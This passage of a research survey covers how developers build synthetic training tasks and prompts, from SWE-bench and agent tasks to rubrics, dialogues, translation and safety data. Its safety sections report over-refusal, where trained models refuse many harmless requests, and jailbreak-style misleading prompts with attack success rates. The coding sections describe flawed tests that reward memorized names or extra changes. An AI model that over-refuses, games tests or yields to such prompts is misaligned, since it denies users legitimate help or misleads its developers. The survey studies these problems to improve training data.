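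Later methods start from whole repositories, meaning a project's code together with its history and usually its tests. *SERA* (2026) describes the standard approach, using SWE-smith (2025) as its example:

1. The developer starts with a repository that passes all its tests.
2. A program inserts a bug that makes some tests fail.
3. A model writes a description of the problem, like one that a user might report.
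4. The teacher tries to fix the code.
5. The developer keeps the attempt if the tests pass again.

Inserting bugs into working software solves much of the construction problem in advance, because the software already runs and a working solution exists. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the teacher, each recorded attempt cost about $0.52, including the written description. The weakness is realism, since an inserted bug may be unlike the mistakes programmers make, and the method produces repairs rather than requests for new features. *SERA* also notes that the teacher's ability largely limits what the trained model can learn from such attempts.

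### How few real code changes become tasks

Building tasks from real code changes gives more realistic problems but requires discarding most of the changes. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them in two stages.

| Stage | Remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | |
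| Accepted into the project, linked to a reported issue and including changes to tests | 11,407 | 12% |
| Software installs, and the tests show that the change fixes something | 2,294 | 20% |

About one pull request in 41 became a task. The first filter removed pull requests with no linked issue or no new tests. For each one left, a program rebuilt the project as it was before the change, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the programmer's fix and ran them again. At least one test had to go from failing to passing. Jimenez and colleagues also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, because a model could not be expected to guess the function's name from the issue.

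The share of pull requests that became tasks varied greatly between projects. Django, a web framework, yielded 850 tasks from 16,914 pull requests, about one in 20. Flask, a smaller web framework, yielded 11 from 2,434, about one in 220. A training set built this way therefore overrepresents projects with orderly records and software that still installs, unless the developer sets quotas.

The number of examples discarded also depends on the training method. Instruction tuning needs no grader, so Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 further examples from 37 other projects without requiring that they include changes to tests.

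Later reviews found that many of the surviving tasks were still faulty. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Hall reports that the reviewers flagged more than two thirds of the tasks for removal. Then came OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 of the 500 that the model o3 did not solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4%:

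- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the 500 in the set. OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the rate among all 500 could be higher, but it is probably well below 59.4%.

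One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show variables' declared types. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. Code that draws the diagrams correctly but uses another name for the function fails before the tests examine any diagram. SWE-bench's filter for newly introduced names was meant to remove such cases but evidently missed this one.

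If a developer trained a model on this task, an attempt would earn reward only if it used the right name. The model could produce that name through a lucky guess or because it had memorized the project's later code. OpenAI found signs of such memorization in GPT-5.2. In a Django task whose tests required an unmentioned parameter, `edit_only`, the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. Reinforcing that attempt would make the model more likely to use memorized details and less likely to produce equally good solutions with other names.

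Tests can also be too wide, checking for fixes the prompt doesn't request. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one fault in a function, but its tests cover three. Models often fixed the described fault and still failed. Training on this task would penalize models for doing what the user asked, and might reward them for making extra changes in case hidden tests check for them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found similar flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark. A review by AI agents and researchers judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault the engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% in the first review. Weak tests are easy to miss in training because they raise the success rate. OpenAI traces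 many of the faults to the source material, because programmers write tests to check their own change, not to judge every possible solution. Synthetic tasks that reuse those tests have the same problem.

### Tasks for agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Hall's four components of a task are a useful checklist for agent tasks. If the task is to move a customer's flight, the world is a database of flights, bookings and customers. The intent is the customer's request, the tools search and change bookings, and the grader checks the final state of the database. The grader should accept any flight that meets the request and check that the agent didn't change anyone else's booking.

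The records in the world have to be consistent with one another. A generator that fills in tables directly might create a refund for a ticket nobody bought. *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026) instead has an agent create the records through the simulated business's software interfaces, which enforce its rules, so the agent has to buy a ticket before it can create a refund. The records satisfied every constraint in all ten test environments, although valid records can still be unrepresentative of a real company's.

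Another common fault is that tasks lack information the agent needs. *WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) plans each piece of work by mapping the facts it depends on and where the agent can find them. The system then uses a trial run to find what is missing and repairs the task without changing its purpose. It produced 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations this way. When tested separately, planning and repair each reduced faults and improved the trained models.

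Exploring an environment before writing the task also helps keep requests feasible. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) assigned 250 personas to each of six web environments and generated two tasks from each of the 1,500 explorations. The generator also wrote hints for the judge, because the last page an agent visits often doesn't show whether it succeeded. According to the judge, the teacher completed 2,322 of the 3,000 tasks.

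### VADE and open-ended professional work

Many professional tasks have no database state or test to check. For these tasks, *VADE* (Chen, Lyu et al., November 2026) builds and verifies the answer before writing the question. The method relies on the fact that an analysis is hard to produce from scattered documents but much easier to check once someone has collected the evidence.

One of their finance tasks concerns SouthState, a US bank whose allowance for bad loans rose by 33% in six months. The question is whether this indicates riskier loans. The process works like this:

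1. Agents look through public sources for an analysis that the evidence can support. They tie each claim to an exact quotation and drop candidates without a unique answer.
2. A worker agent reopens the sources, writes out every calculation and produces the reference analysis. The bank's total loans grew by 39%, so the allowance fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans. The rise therefore doesn't indicate riskier lending.
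3. Another agent receives the objective, the evidence and a description of the required outputs, but not their values. It has to reach the same conclusions independently.
4. A further agent compares the two analyses and reopens the evidence, since both could share a false premise. If the task is at fault, it goes back for repair. If the agent reproducing the analysis made the mistake, a fresh attempt follows.
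5. Only now does a worker write the question, together with a scoring contract. This lists the values and judgments that an answer must contain, acceptable alternatives, and errors that fail the whole answer.
6. One reviewer judges the question from the solver's point of view. Another checks that the question, reference and contract agree.

The SouthState contract has eight required items and seven fatal errors. One fatal error is claiming that the bank's acquisitions caused the change, because the evidence doesn't establish that they did. All six models tested reached the right overall conclusion, but three made this claim. A grader that checked only the overall conclusion would have rewarded all six.

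VADE delivered 1,000 finance tasks, one for every 2.9 candidates. This survival rate is much higher than SWE-bench's, partly because VADE repairs faulty tasks. At least 76.7% of the delivered tasks needed a repair. The most common fault was a mismatch between question and contract, such as when the grader would check for an item that the question never requested. Wrong answers were a less common problem. Independent reproduction exposed faults in only 5.9% of finance candidates, while the final consistency review sent back 47% of the tasks at first reading.

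Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the tasks and found 93.5% sound. Of the 12 with confirmed problems, nine involved unfair scoring. Chen and colleagues also compared writing the question first with writing it last on 20 cases. When an agent wrote the question first, 15 cases led to an answer that appeared to pass verification, but five of those needed details corrected beforehand. When the question was written last, only one of the 20 needed such a correction.

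Training Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts at 400 finance tasks raised its pass rate on 75 held-out tasks from 6.7% (5 tasks) to 21.3% (16 tasks). Its score on the public questions of Finance Agent Benchmark v2, an outside test, rose from 29.6% to 51.9%. These are useful gains from a small dataset, though both tests are small too. The method uses a lot of tokens, 24.4 million to build a typical task. It also can't produce tasks that depend on unpublished evidence or on questions of professional judgment that the sources don't settle.

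### Building tasks from an agent's failures

VADE mostly starts from source documents, but a developer can also start from what an agent gets wrong. ServiceNow's *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, 2026) reportedly uses the target agent's failures, along with a stronger teacher's successful attempts, to generate new, verified tasks in the same environment.

Suppose an agent keeps ordering replacement laptops without checking whether the old ones are under warranty. The teacher's successful attempt shows which records matter and which tools to use. A generator could then vary the employee, the device and the warranty date, while the grader checks whether the agent ordered a replacement only when the rules allowed it. Some of the new tasks need an expired warranty, because if every laptop were still covered, an agent could earn full reward by refusing every order.

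Reusing an environment saves most of the construction work, but reuse may become less valuable as the dataset grows. Toshev (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, varied the tools, databases and tasks across a set of 458,752 synthetic tasks and trained 849 models on different mixtures of them. With larger data budgets, adding more varied tools and databases improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than adding tasks did. A developer might therefore use an agent's failures to fix particular weaknesses in an environment where it will work, and spend more of a large budget on building new environments.

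## Prompts for open-ended requests, conversations and other languages

No program can determine whether a letter is persuasive or advice is sensible. Many developers who generate prompts for such tasks therefore now generate a rubric with each prompt for grading the answers.

### Writing a rubric with the prompt

Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, describe a method called POP, in which one model does every job:

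1. The model reads a passage and writes a prompt from it, along with a reference answer.
2. It answers the prompt 32 times without seeing the passage.
3. With the passage in view again, it writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria that should separate the good answers from the bad.
4. It scores every answer against the rubric.
5. The best and worst answers become a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal or their lengths differ by more than 100 words.

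The passage gives the grader information the model lacked when it answered, so the model can catch some of its own mistakes. With about 2,500 prompts per task, POP raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50.1% to 53.8% on Arena-Hard and from 59.8 to 62.6 on a creative-writing test. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written rubrics, the score rose only from 40.4 to 41.1. Instruction tuning on the reference answers lowered all three scores, so the gains seem to come from comparing answers.

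Suppose a generator writes this prompt: "My landlord hasn't fixed the boiler for nine days and I've phoned twice. Write a letter that gets it fixed but keeps us on good terms." These are some rubric items it might attach, with better versions:

| Poor item | What is wrong with it | Better item | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is well written | Nearly every letter passes | Asks for the repair by a specific date | 5 |
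| Includes the facts from the request | The judge may see only the letter and this item | States that the boiler has been broken for nine days | 5 |
| Is polite and mentions the calls | It combines two requirements | Mentions that the tenant has phoned twice | 3 |
| Is no harsher than item 2 requires | It depends on another item | Makes no threat to withhold rent or sue | 3 |
| Opens by thanking the landlord | Other friendly openings would do as well | Contains at least one friendly sentence | 1 |

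The weights follow Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, who give critical items 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. If $v(c_k,y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets criterion $c_k$ and 0 otherwise, the answer's score is

$$s(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v(c_k,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A letter that gives no date but meets the other four items scores 12/17, or 0.71. A judge has to mark items like these, but a program can check a word limit, so *RubricHub* (2026) separates the two kinds of item.

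A clearly worded item can still reward the wrong thing. Rubricon therefore tests each item on five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, with three judgments per answer. It subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. If the stronger model's letters pass an item about asking for a date in 12 of 15 judgments and the weaker model's pass in 3 of 9, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. An item such as "apologises for troubling the landlord" might have pass rates of 0.20 and 0.67, a difference of −0.47. Rubricon removes any item with a difference below −0.10, and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

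To find items missing from the rubric, a model writes an answer that meets every item, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists what the answer still lacks. For example, a letter could meet all five items above without saying when someone can visit to make the repair. Another step does the same with deliberately bad answers.

Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's scores agreed with expert rubrics' scores 9% better than the best alternative method's did. Qwen3.5-9B also scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench when trained with Rubricon's rubrics than with the strongest competitor's. One weakness is that Rubricon assumes the stronger model's answers are better, so an item that merely rewards one of that model's habits, such as using headings, would also pass the test.

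Developers can also add rubrics to prompts they already have. *OpenRubrics* (2025) derives rubrics from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, including answers to Magpie prompts. For *Writer-R1* (2026), a model expanded 6,000 writing prompts to 19,000 by changing the scenario and source material but keeping the type of task. It then wrote a rubric for each prompt. *R2-Write* (2026) uses one rubric for the content a prompt requires and another for general quality, which should help identify writing that covers every point but is dull to read.

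### Writing the user's next turn

To generate conversations, a developer also has to decide who writes the user's side.

| Method | How the user's next turn is written | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted turns | A generator writes it without seeing the assistant's answers | Cheap, and the conversation can't drift | The user never reacts to an answer |
| Simulated user | A separate model with its own role reads each answer and replies | The user can react | The simulated user may forget its role or never stop |
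| Self-talk | One model writes both sides, turn by turn or as a complete script | Simple to set up | The two sides may fit together too neatly |

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, March 2026) uses scripted user turns. It starts from a single prompt, usually taken from a real chat, and has GPT-4.1 write related questions or paraphrases of it. These become the earlier user turns, and the original prompt comes last. The related questions represent a user exploring a subject, and the paraphrases represent one who is unhappy with the answer and asks again. Before the request for a goldfish poem, for example, the user might ask how long goldfish live. Each conversation has two to eight user turns, and GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3 32B writes the answers. For preference pairs, a stronger model writes the chosen answer and a weaker one writes the rejected answer.

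To test the result, a judge compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with the same model's answer to the final request alone. A score below 50% means the conversation made the answer worse. All the models below start from the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B.

| Training | Conversation against single request | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
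| Instruction tuning, 10,000 scripted conversations | 42.9% | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| Instruction tuning, 10,000 scripted and self-talk | 41.9% | 72.8% | 63.2% |
| DPO without added conversations | 35.0% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| DPO with 10,000 scripted conversations | 41.2% | 81.5% | 68.3% |
| DPO with 20,000 scripted and self-talk | 44.2% | 82.8% | 68.0% |

Instruction tuning on the conversations helped in long chats but lowered both IFEval and MMLU scores by about five points, while DPO gave a similar final score with almost no drop on either benchmark. Graf and colleagues therefore recommend using the conversations for preference training, or using a strong teacher.

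Much of the gain remains without the earlier turns, however. When Graf and colleagues cut the mixed conversations down to one turn, instruction tuning still raised the score from 30.1% to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the full conversations. With DPO, the one-turn versions gave about two thirds of the gain. Adding more chat data therefore seems to have helped a great deal. The test conversations also resemble the training data in that each user turn makes sense by itself, so the results provide little evidence about requests such as "make the second verse sadder", which depend on the previous answer.

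### Synthetic counselling and the course of a conversation

Reacting to the other person matters a great deal in counselling. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, a November 2026 study, compared ten sets of counselling dialogues, three of which they generated themselves. Their reference was ESConv, 1,300 real chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. A model labelled the emotion in each message, and the researchers converted the patient's emotions into distress scores. They then measured:

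- when distress first falls to a low level, and whether it stays there
- the share of dialogues that follow each of five typical courses, such as early resolution or unresolved distress
- the average distance between the distress curves of two dialogues, as a measure of variety
- how much the counsellor's message helps predict the patient's next state

The last measure is the conditional mutual information $I(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)$, where $X_t$ is the counsellor's technique or emotion, and $Y_t$ and $Y_{t+1}$ are the patient's distress levels before and after the message. Two speakers can seem to respond to each other when each is only following a fixed schedule. To correct for this, Gong and colleagues shuffled counsellor messages among moments with the same patient state and stage of conversation, recomputed the measure, and subtracted the result from the original value.

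| Dialogues | How they were made | Most common course | Variety | Response to counsellor's emotion, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Real people | Early resolution, 30% | 1.08 | 0.019 |
| SimPsyDial | Two models, with each patient based on a real request for help | Late recovery, 29% | 1.01 | 0.004 |
| CACTUS | One model, working from an intake form and a therapy plan | Late recovery, 34% | 0.91 | 0.009 |
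| The study's one-model scripts | One model with general instructions | Steady improvement, 45% | 0.81 | 0.007 |
| The study's two-model dialogues | Two models with general instructions | Unresolved distress, 78% | 0.73 | 0.002 |

In an earlier batch of two-model dialogues, 93% followed the same unresolved course, even though the emotions and counselling techniques were fairly varied. A developer who checked only the wording or the labels could easily miss this. Simulated patients also sometimes took on the counsellor's role, and many conversations continued until the turn limit.

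SimPsyDial and CACTUS came closest to the real mix of courses. One used two models and the other used one, so a detailed starting point for each patient may matter more than the number of models. The datasets also differ in language, generator and instructions, so this conclusion is tentative.

No fully synthetic set came close to ESConv in how much patients responded to the counsellor's emotion. CACTUS matched ESConv in how much they responded to the counsellor's technique (0.040 bits against 0.039), but one model wrote both sides of the CACTUS conversations from a plan, so the match may come from the shared author rather than from patients reacting to the counsellor.

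More detailed instructions made the overall course of the dialogues more varied but barely improved the patients' reactions. When Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o different starting conditions for each dialogue, such as a guarded patient or a problem that one conversation can't solve, the share of dialogues that followed the most common course fell from 42% to 36%. Telling GPT-4o to make the patient react to the counsellor's last message raised the emotion measure only from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better.

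The comparison isn't entirely fair to the synthetic sets, because peer supporters share their own experiences more than professional counsellors do. Gong and colleagues also didn't train models on the dialogues, so the harm to a trained model is still unmeasured. TurnWise avoids the problem by using requests that need no reaction. Real user turns still seem safer for conversations that need one.

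### Questions about long documents

In *LongMagpie*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) place a document before Magpie's empty user turn, and the model usually writes a question about it. Because small models sometimes continue the document instead, the developers keep only outputs that end with a question mark and have no more than 1,500 characters. The question-mark rule also removes requests such as "Summarise this report."

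The documents average only about 1,600 tokens. The developers added up to ten random documents to make the input longer and harder, so the model had to find the relevant one. They trained a long-context version of Llama 3 8B on 450,000 examples and averaged its scores on three long-context tests.

| Training data | Long-context average | Short-task average |
|---|---|---|
| LongMagpie, up to 10 added documents | 62.6 | 62.4 |
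| LongMagpie, no added documents | 60.2 | 63.2 |
| ChatQA 2, an existing long-context set | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary Magpie prompts, joined together | 59.6 | 63.3 |
| LongMagpie mixed with short UltraChat conversations | 61.6 | 64.1 |

Without the added documents, LongMagpie is no better than ChatQA 2, so its advantage seems to come from the distracting text rather than the questions. Adding too many documents also hurts, and the average score falls to 60.9 with up to 80. The average was also lower when a 7-billion-parameter model generated the data (59.6) than when a 70-billion-parameter model did (62.6). Because the added documents are random, this training probably teaches a model to find a passage more than to combine evidence from several. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the data contain few tasks with long answers.

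### Translating prompts

Translating a prompt into another language can ruin the task even when the translation is correct. A translator may fix the grammar mistake that the model was supposed to find. Rhyming words may no longer rhyme, and a ten-word answer may become twelve words long.

For *EuroAlpaca*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) used a model to sort 51,760 Alpaca examples by this risk. The model classified 54% as translatable in full, 25% as needing some part left unchanged, such as code or fixed labels, and 21% as needing a new version of the task, such as a new grammar mistake in the target language. A final step checked and corrected each example.

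They then trained four small models in 50 European languages. Before training, the models followed 30.9% of precise instructions. Training on plain translations lowered this to 21.7%, while training on the EuroAlpaca data raised it to 34.9%. Plain translations also brought the models' answers closer in wording to reference answers, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the drop in instruction following. Part of EuroAlpaca's advantage may come from its editor, a much stronger model than the translation system.

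How the answers are produced also matters. Bactrian-X, an older dataset, translates the prompts but uses a model to write new answers in the target language. On the 20 languages it shares with EuroAlpaca, training on Bactrian-X gave a score of 40.1%, compared with 38.5% for EuroAlpaca.

### Rewriting translations or generating directly

A translated prompt can work well and still be about American life. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cohere, translated real English prompts into 12 languages, up to 10,000 per language. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote them to sound natural, and from these versions it made others that fit local culture or were harder. In a German example, a question about Thanksgiving food first uses the German name for a harvest festival, and the cultural version asks about Christmas in Germany instead.

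Gemma also wrote all the answers, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. The win rates are against the model trained on plain translations.

| Prompts | Global-MMLU (knowledge) | MGSM (mathematics) | Win rate, hard requests | Win rate, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | 56.2% | | |
| Natural | 53.1% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Cultural | 57.9% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
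| Difficult | 54.5% | 65.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half cultural, half difficult | 57.2% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 66.9% |

More natural wording helped with open-ended writing but hardly changed the knowledge and mathematics scores. Changing the content of the prompts helped much more. The difficult prompts got answers more than twice as long, which gave the model more text to learn from, but they also tended to repeat the same kinds of constraint. The cultural version's answers were slightly shorter than those to plain translations, so length can't explain its gains. Why local references added ten points in mathematics is less clear.

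Most of the open-ended test prompts were themselves translations, and human raters checked only two languages. The method also depends on the rewriting model's proficiency in the language. In Basque and Welsh, the natural versions gave lower mathematics scores than plain translation.

A generator can also write prompts directly in the target language, as TaP's did in Chinese. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared this method with translating English prompts and with answering existing prompts in the target language, using three teacher models and 10,000 examples per method. The score it uses combines data quality with the trained model's results, and zero is average.

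| Language and teacher | Generate | Translate | Answer existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, Gemma 3 27B | 2.14 | 2.09 | 1.21 |
| German, Aya Expanse 32B | 1.47 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| German, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.39 | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| Arabic, Gemma 3 27B | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Arabic, Aya Expanse 32B | −0.28 | 0.15 | −1.35 |
| Arabic, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.87 | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| Indonesian, Gemma 3 27B | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
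| Indonesian, Aya Expanse 32B | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Indonesian, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Direct generation was the best method with every teacher in German. Miranda and colleagues suspect that the German seed prompts were better. In Arabic and Indonesian, direct generation was never the best, although it nearly tied for first once. The best method in those languages depended on the teacher, so a small trial with the intended teacher is worth running before generating a full set. Miranda and colleagues did not test translations rewritten with Cohere's method, which might have done better than plain translations.

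## Prompts for teaching values, honesty and refusal

Mathematics prompts give a model practice at a skill, while prompts about values usually help teach it when to refuse a request, disagree with the user or admit not knowing. The model needs examples of when not to do these things as well as when to do them. A model trained only on refusals can reach a low loss by refusing everything, so the training set also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

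### Four kinds of prompt on one topic

Developers often sort safety prompts by whether the request is harmful and whether its wording is plain or misleading. For the privacy of medical records, the four kinds might look like this:

| | Harmless, so the model should answer | Harmful, so the model should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | How do I get a copy of my own medical records? | Show me my neighbour's medical records. |
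| Misleadingly worded | A long spy story set in a hospital, which ends by asking how hospitals keep records private | The request for the neighbour's records, presented as something innocent |

Without harmless stories like the spy story, every elaborate prompt in the data leads to a refusal, so the rule "refuse elaborate stories" fits the data as well as "protect other people's records". The model may learn the first rule because elaborate wording is easier to detect.

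*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a synthetic set of about 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts, in both plain and misleading forms. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests across 13 risk categories. It also wrote 50,050 plain harmless ones that share keywords with harmful requests or discuss sensitive topics, such as a question about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi. Models then rewrote both groups in misleading form, which gave 82,728 harmful and 78,706 harmless prompts. Each misleading harmful prompt kept the refusal written for its plain version.

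The developers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples and different parts of WildJailbreak. The table shows how often each model made each kind of mistake.

| Safety prompts in training | Plain harmful, answered | Misleading harmful, answered | Plain harmless, refused | Misleading harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
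| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Both misleading kinds | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Misleading harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |

Leaving out the misleading harmless prompts hurt helpfulness the most. It raised the refusal rate on such requests from 2.8% to 54.8% for the model trained on misleading prompts. Leaving out the plain harmless prompts had much less effect, raising refusals of plain harmless requests from 6.4% to 10.4%. Training on plain prompts alone also gave little protection against misleading ones.

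The misleading test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, which probably makes the results look better than they should. On a separate set of human-written attacks, the full mix lowered the success rate from 66% to 14%, a large improvement but still well above the 1.7% on the misleading prompts.

A contrasting set also teaches the model to draw the line between answering and refusing where the set's developers drew it. One of WildJailbreak's examples of a harmful prompt asks the model to diagnose the user's symptoms and say whether they indicate a psychotic disorder. Many developers would now want the model to answer that prompt carefully rather than refuse. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a training set that reuses WildJailbreak's prompts. Anyone who does the same should first check the labels against their own policy.

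### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, remains a common side effect of safety training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to misleading harmful prompts the same way it already responded to the plain versions. On one test, the success rate of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the trained model answered only about three quarters of harmless requests that looked harmful, substantially fewer than before. The training data contained no harmless prompts, and Irpan and colleagues expected adding some to solve the problem.

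Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested that remedy on two small Llama 3 chat models. They had each model answer 5,000 misleading harmful prompts 64 times, and kept the prompts that sometimes but not always drew a harmful answer. One of the model's own safe answers became the training target. They then trained on half of these prompts, either the half that most often drew harmful answers or a random half, with or without an equal number of misleading harmless prompts. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

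| Training prompts | Misleading harmful, answered | Misleading harmless, refused | Plain harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest harmful half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful half, plus harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful half, plus harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Adding harmless prompts only partly fixed the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. When trained with the hardest harmful prompts, the model still refused more than twice as many harmless requests that looked harmful as it had before. The smaller model did worse, with its refusal rate on these requests rising from 14% to 66%. Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced model. WildJailbreak's balanced mix worked far better, perhaps because it had 50,000 prompts of each kind and 300,000 ordinary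 examples, while Gupta and colleagues used only about 1,200 of each kind and no ordinary examples.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are misleading harmful ones and the rest are plain and harmless. By the table's figures, training on the hardest half plus harmless prompts would prevent about six harmful answers and cause about 970 more refusals of harmless requests. That could be worthwhile if the six answers would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if they would only have been rude. This is a reason to measure over-refusal separately for each category of harm.

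Ordinary questions can help too. The set in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* includes 1,000 exam questions of a kind that models tend to reject.

### Safety categories and their policies

A list of safety categories does more than spread prompts over different risks. It can also determine which rules the teacher follows when it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method built on this idea, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models:

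1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. A program takes prompts already sorted by safety category and puts the policy for that category into the system prompt.
3. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
4. A reward model that can read the policy filters the answers.
5. The program removes the policy from the prompt, and the model trains on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
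6. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

The final training prompt omits the policy, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules itself. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

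*STAR-1* (2025) provides an open version with eight categories, each with a policy that states an objective and gives rules for responding. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more categories, which produced 41,000 prompt-category pairs. It placed a request for help with a deceptive email to steal bank details under privacy, although the request also involves fraud. A teacher that receives only the privacy policy may overlook rules about fraud.

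The prompts still need to include both harmful and harmless requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a later study of the method, starts with prompts of both kinds and labels each one by category.

### From a constitution to prompts

In this field, a constitution is a written set of principles for a model's behaviour. Anthropic introduced training with a constitution in 2022 as Constitutional AI. People wrote some of the prompts and a model generated others, but the principles mainly shaped the later steps. Manning's *Synthetic Data* explains that a model used the principles to criticise and revise answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers.

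Newer methods also derive the prompts from the principles. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) gave small open models 11 characters, from humorous to deliberately malicious. Each character has a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease the user gently. The researchers wrote several prompts by hand for each statement and had Llama 3.3 70B write many more based on those examples. They combined these with an existing set of general prompts.

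A teacher model with the constitution in its system prompt wrote the chosen answers, and the target model, without the constitution, wrote the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the target model wrote 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a biography covering its beliefs and values. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Further training on all 12,000 texts strengthened the character.

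The three target models at first differed considerably in which traits they favoured, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. The correlation rose to 0.87 after they were trained for the same characters. The ten prompts about the model itself produced much more repetitive text than the conversations did, so sampling many answers to a few prompts was a poor substitute for using varied prompts.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), from October, uses a more systematic process for one value at a time, such as engaging with people without condescension. It lists 100 kinds of conversation in which the value matters, writes varied requests for each, and generates answers using a system prompt that describes the value. After filtering, each value has 5,000 examples, or about 50 per kind of conversation. For avoiding condescension, useful prompts would include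 simple questions from adults, where a condescending answer is a real risk.

The right behaviour can also depend on the service the model is used in. A medical service for doctors and a homework app for children need different answers to a question about drug doses. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, shows how to build preference pairs that teach a model to adapt to its system prompt. A teacher model writes two answers to one request, each suited to a different system prompt. Each answer is labelled as chosen under its own system prompt and rejected under the other. Training on these pairs raised one model's accuracy at matching a requested writing style from 60% to 83%, but Gallego did not test the method on safety.

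In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude uses the company's constitution to write training conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset in detail. In the dataset's prompts, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

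1. Claude reads the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, then lists the relevant principles.
2. For each principle it proposes types of prompt, and for each type a scenario that tests the principle.
3. It writes a system prompt and a user's message.
4. It reviews a first answer and rewrites the prompt to make it better and less artificial.
5. It answers the new prompt with the relevant part of the constitution in view.
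6. A fresh copy of Claude rewrites the answer to fit the constitution more closely.

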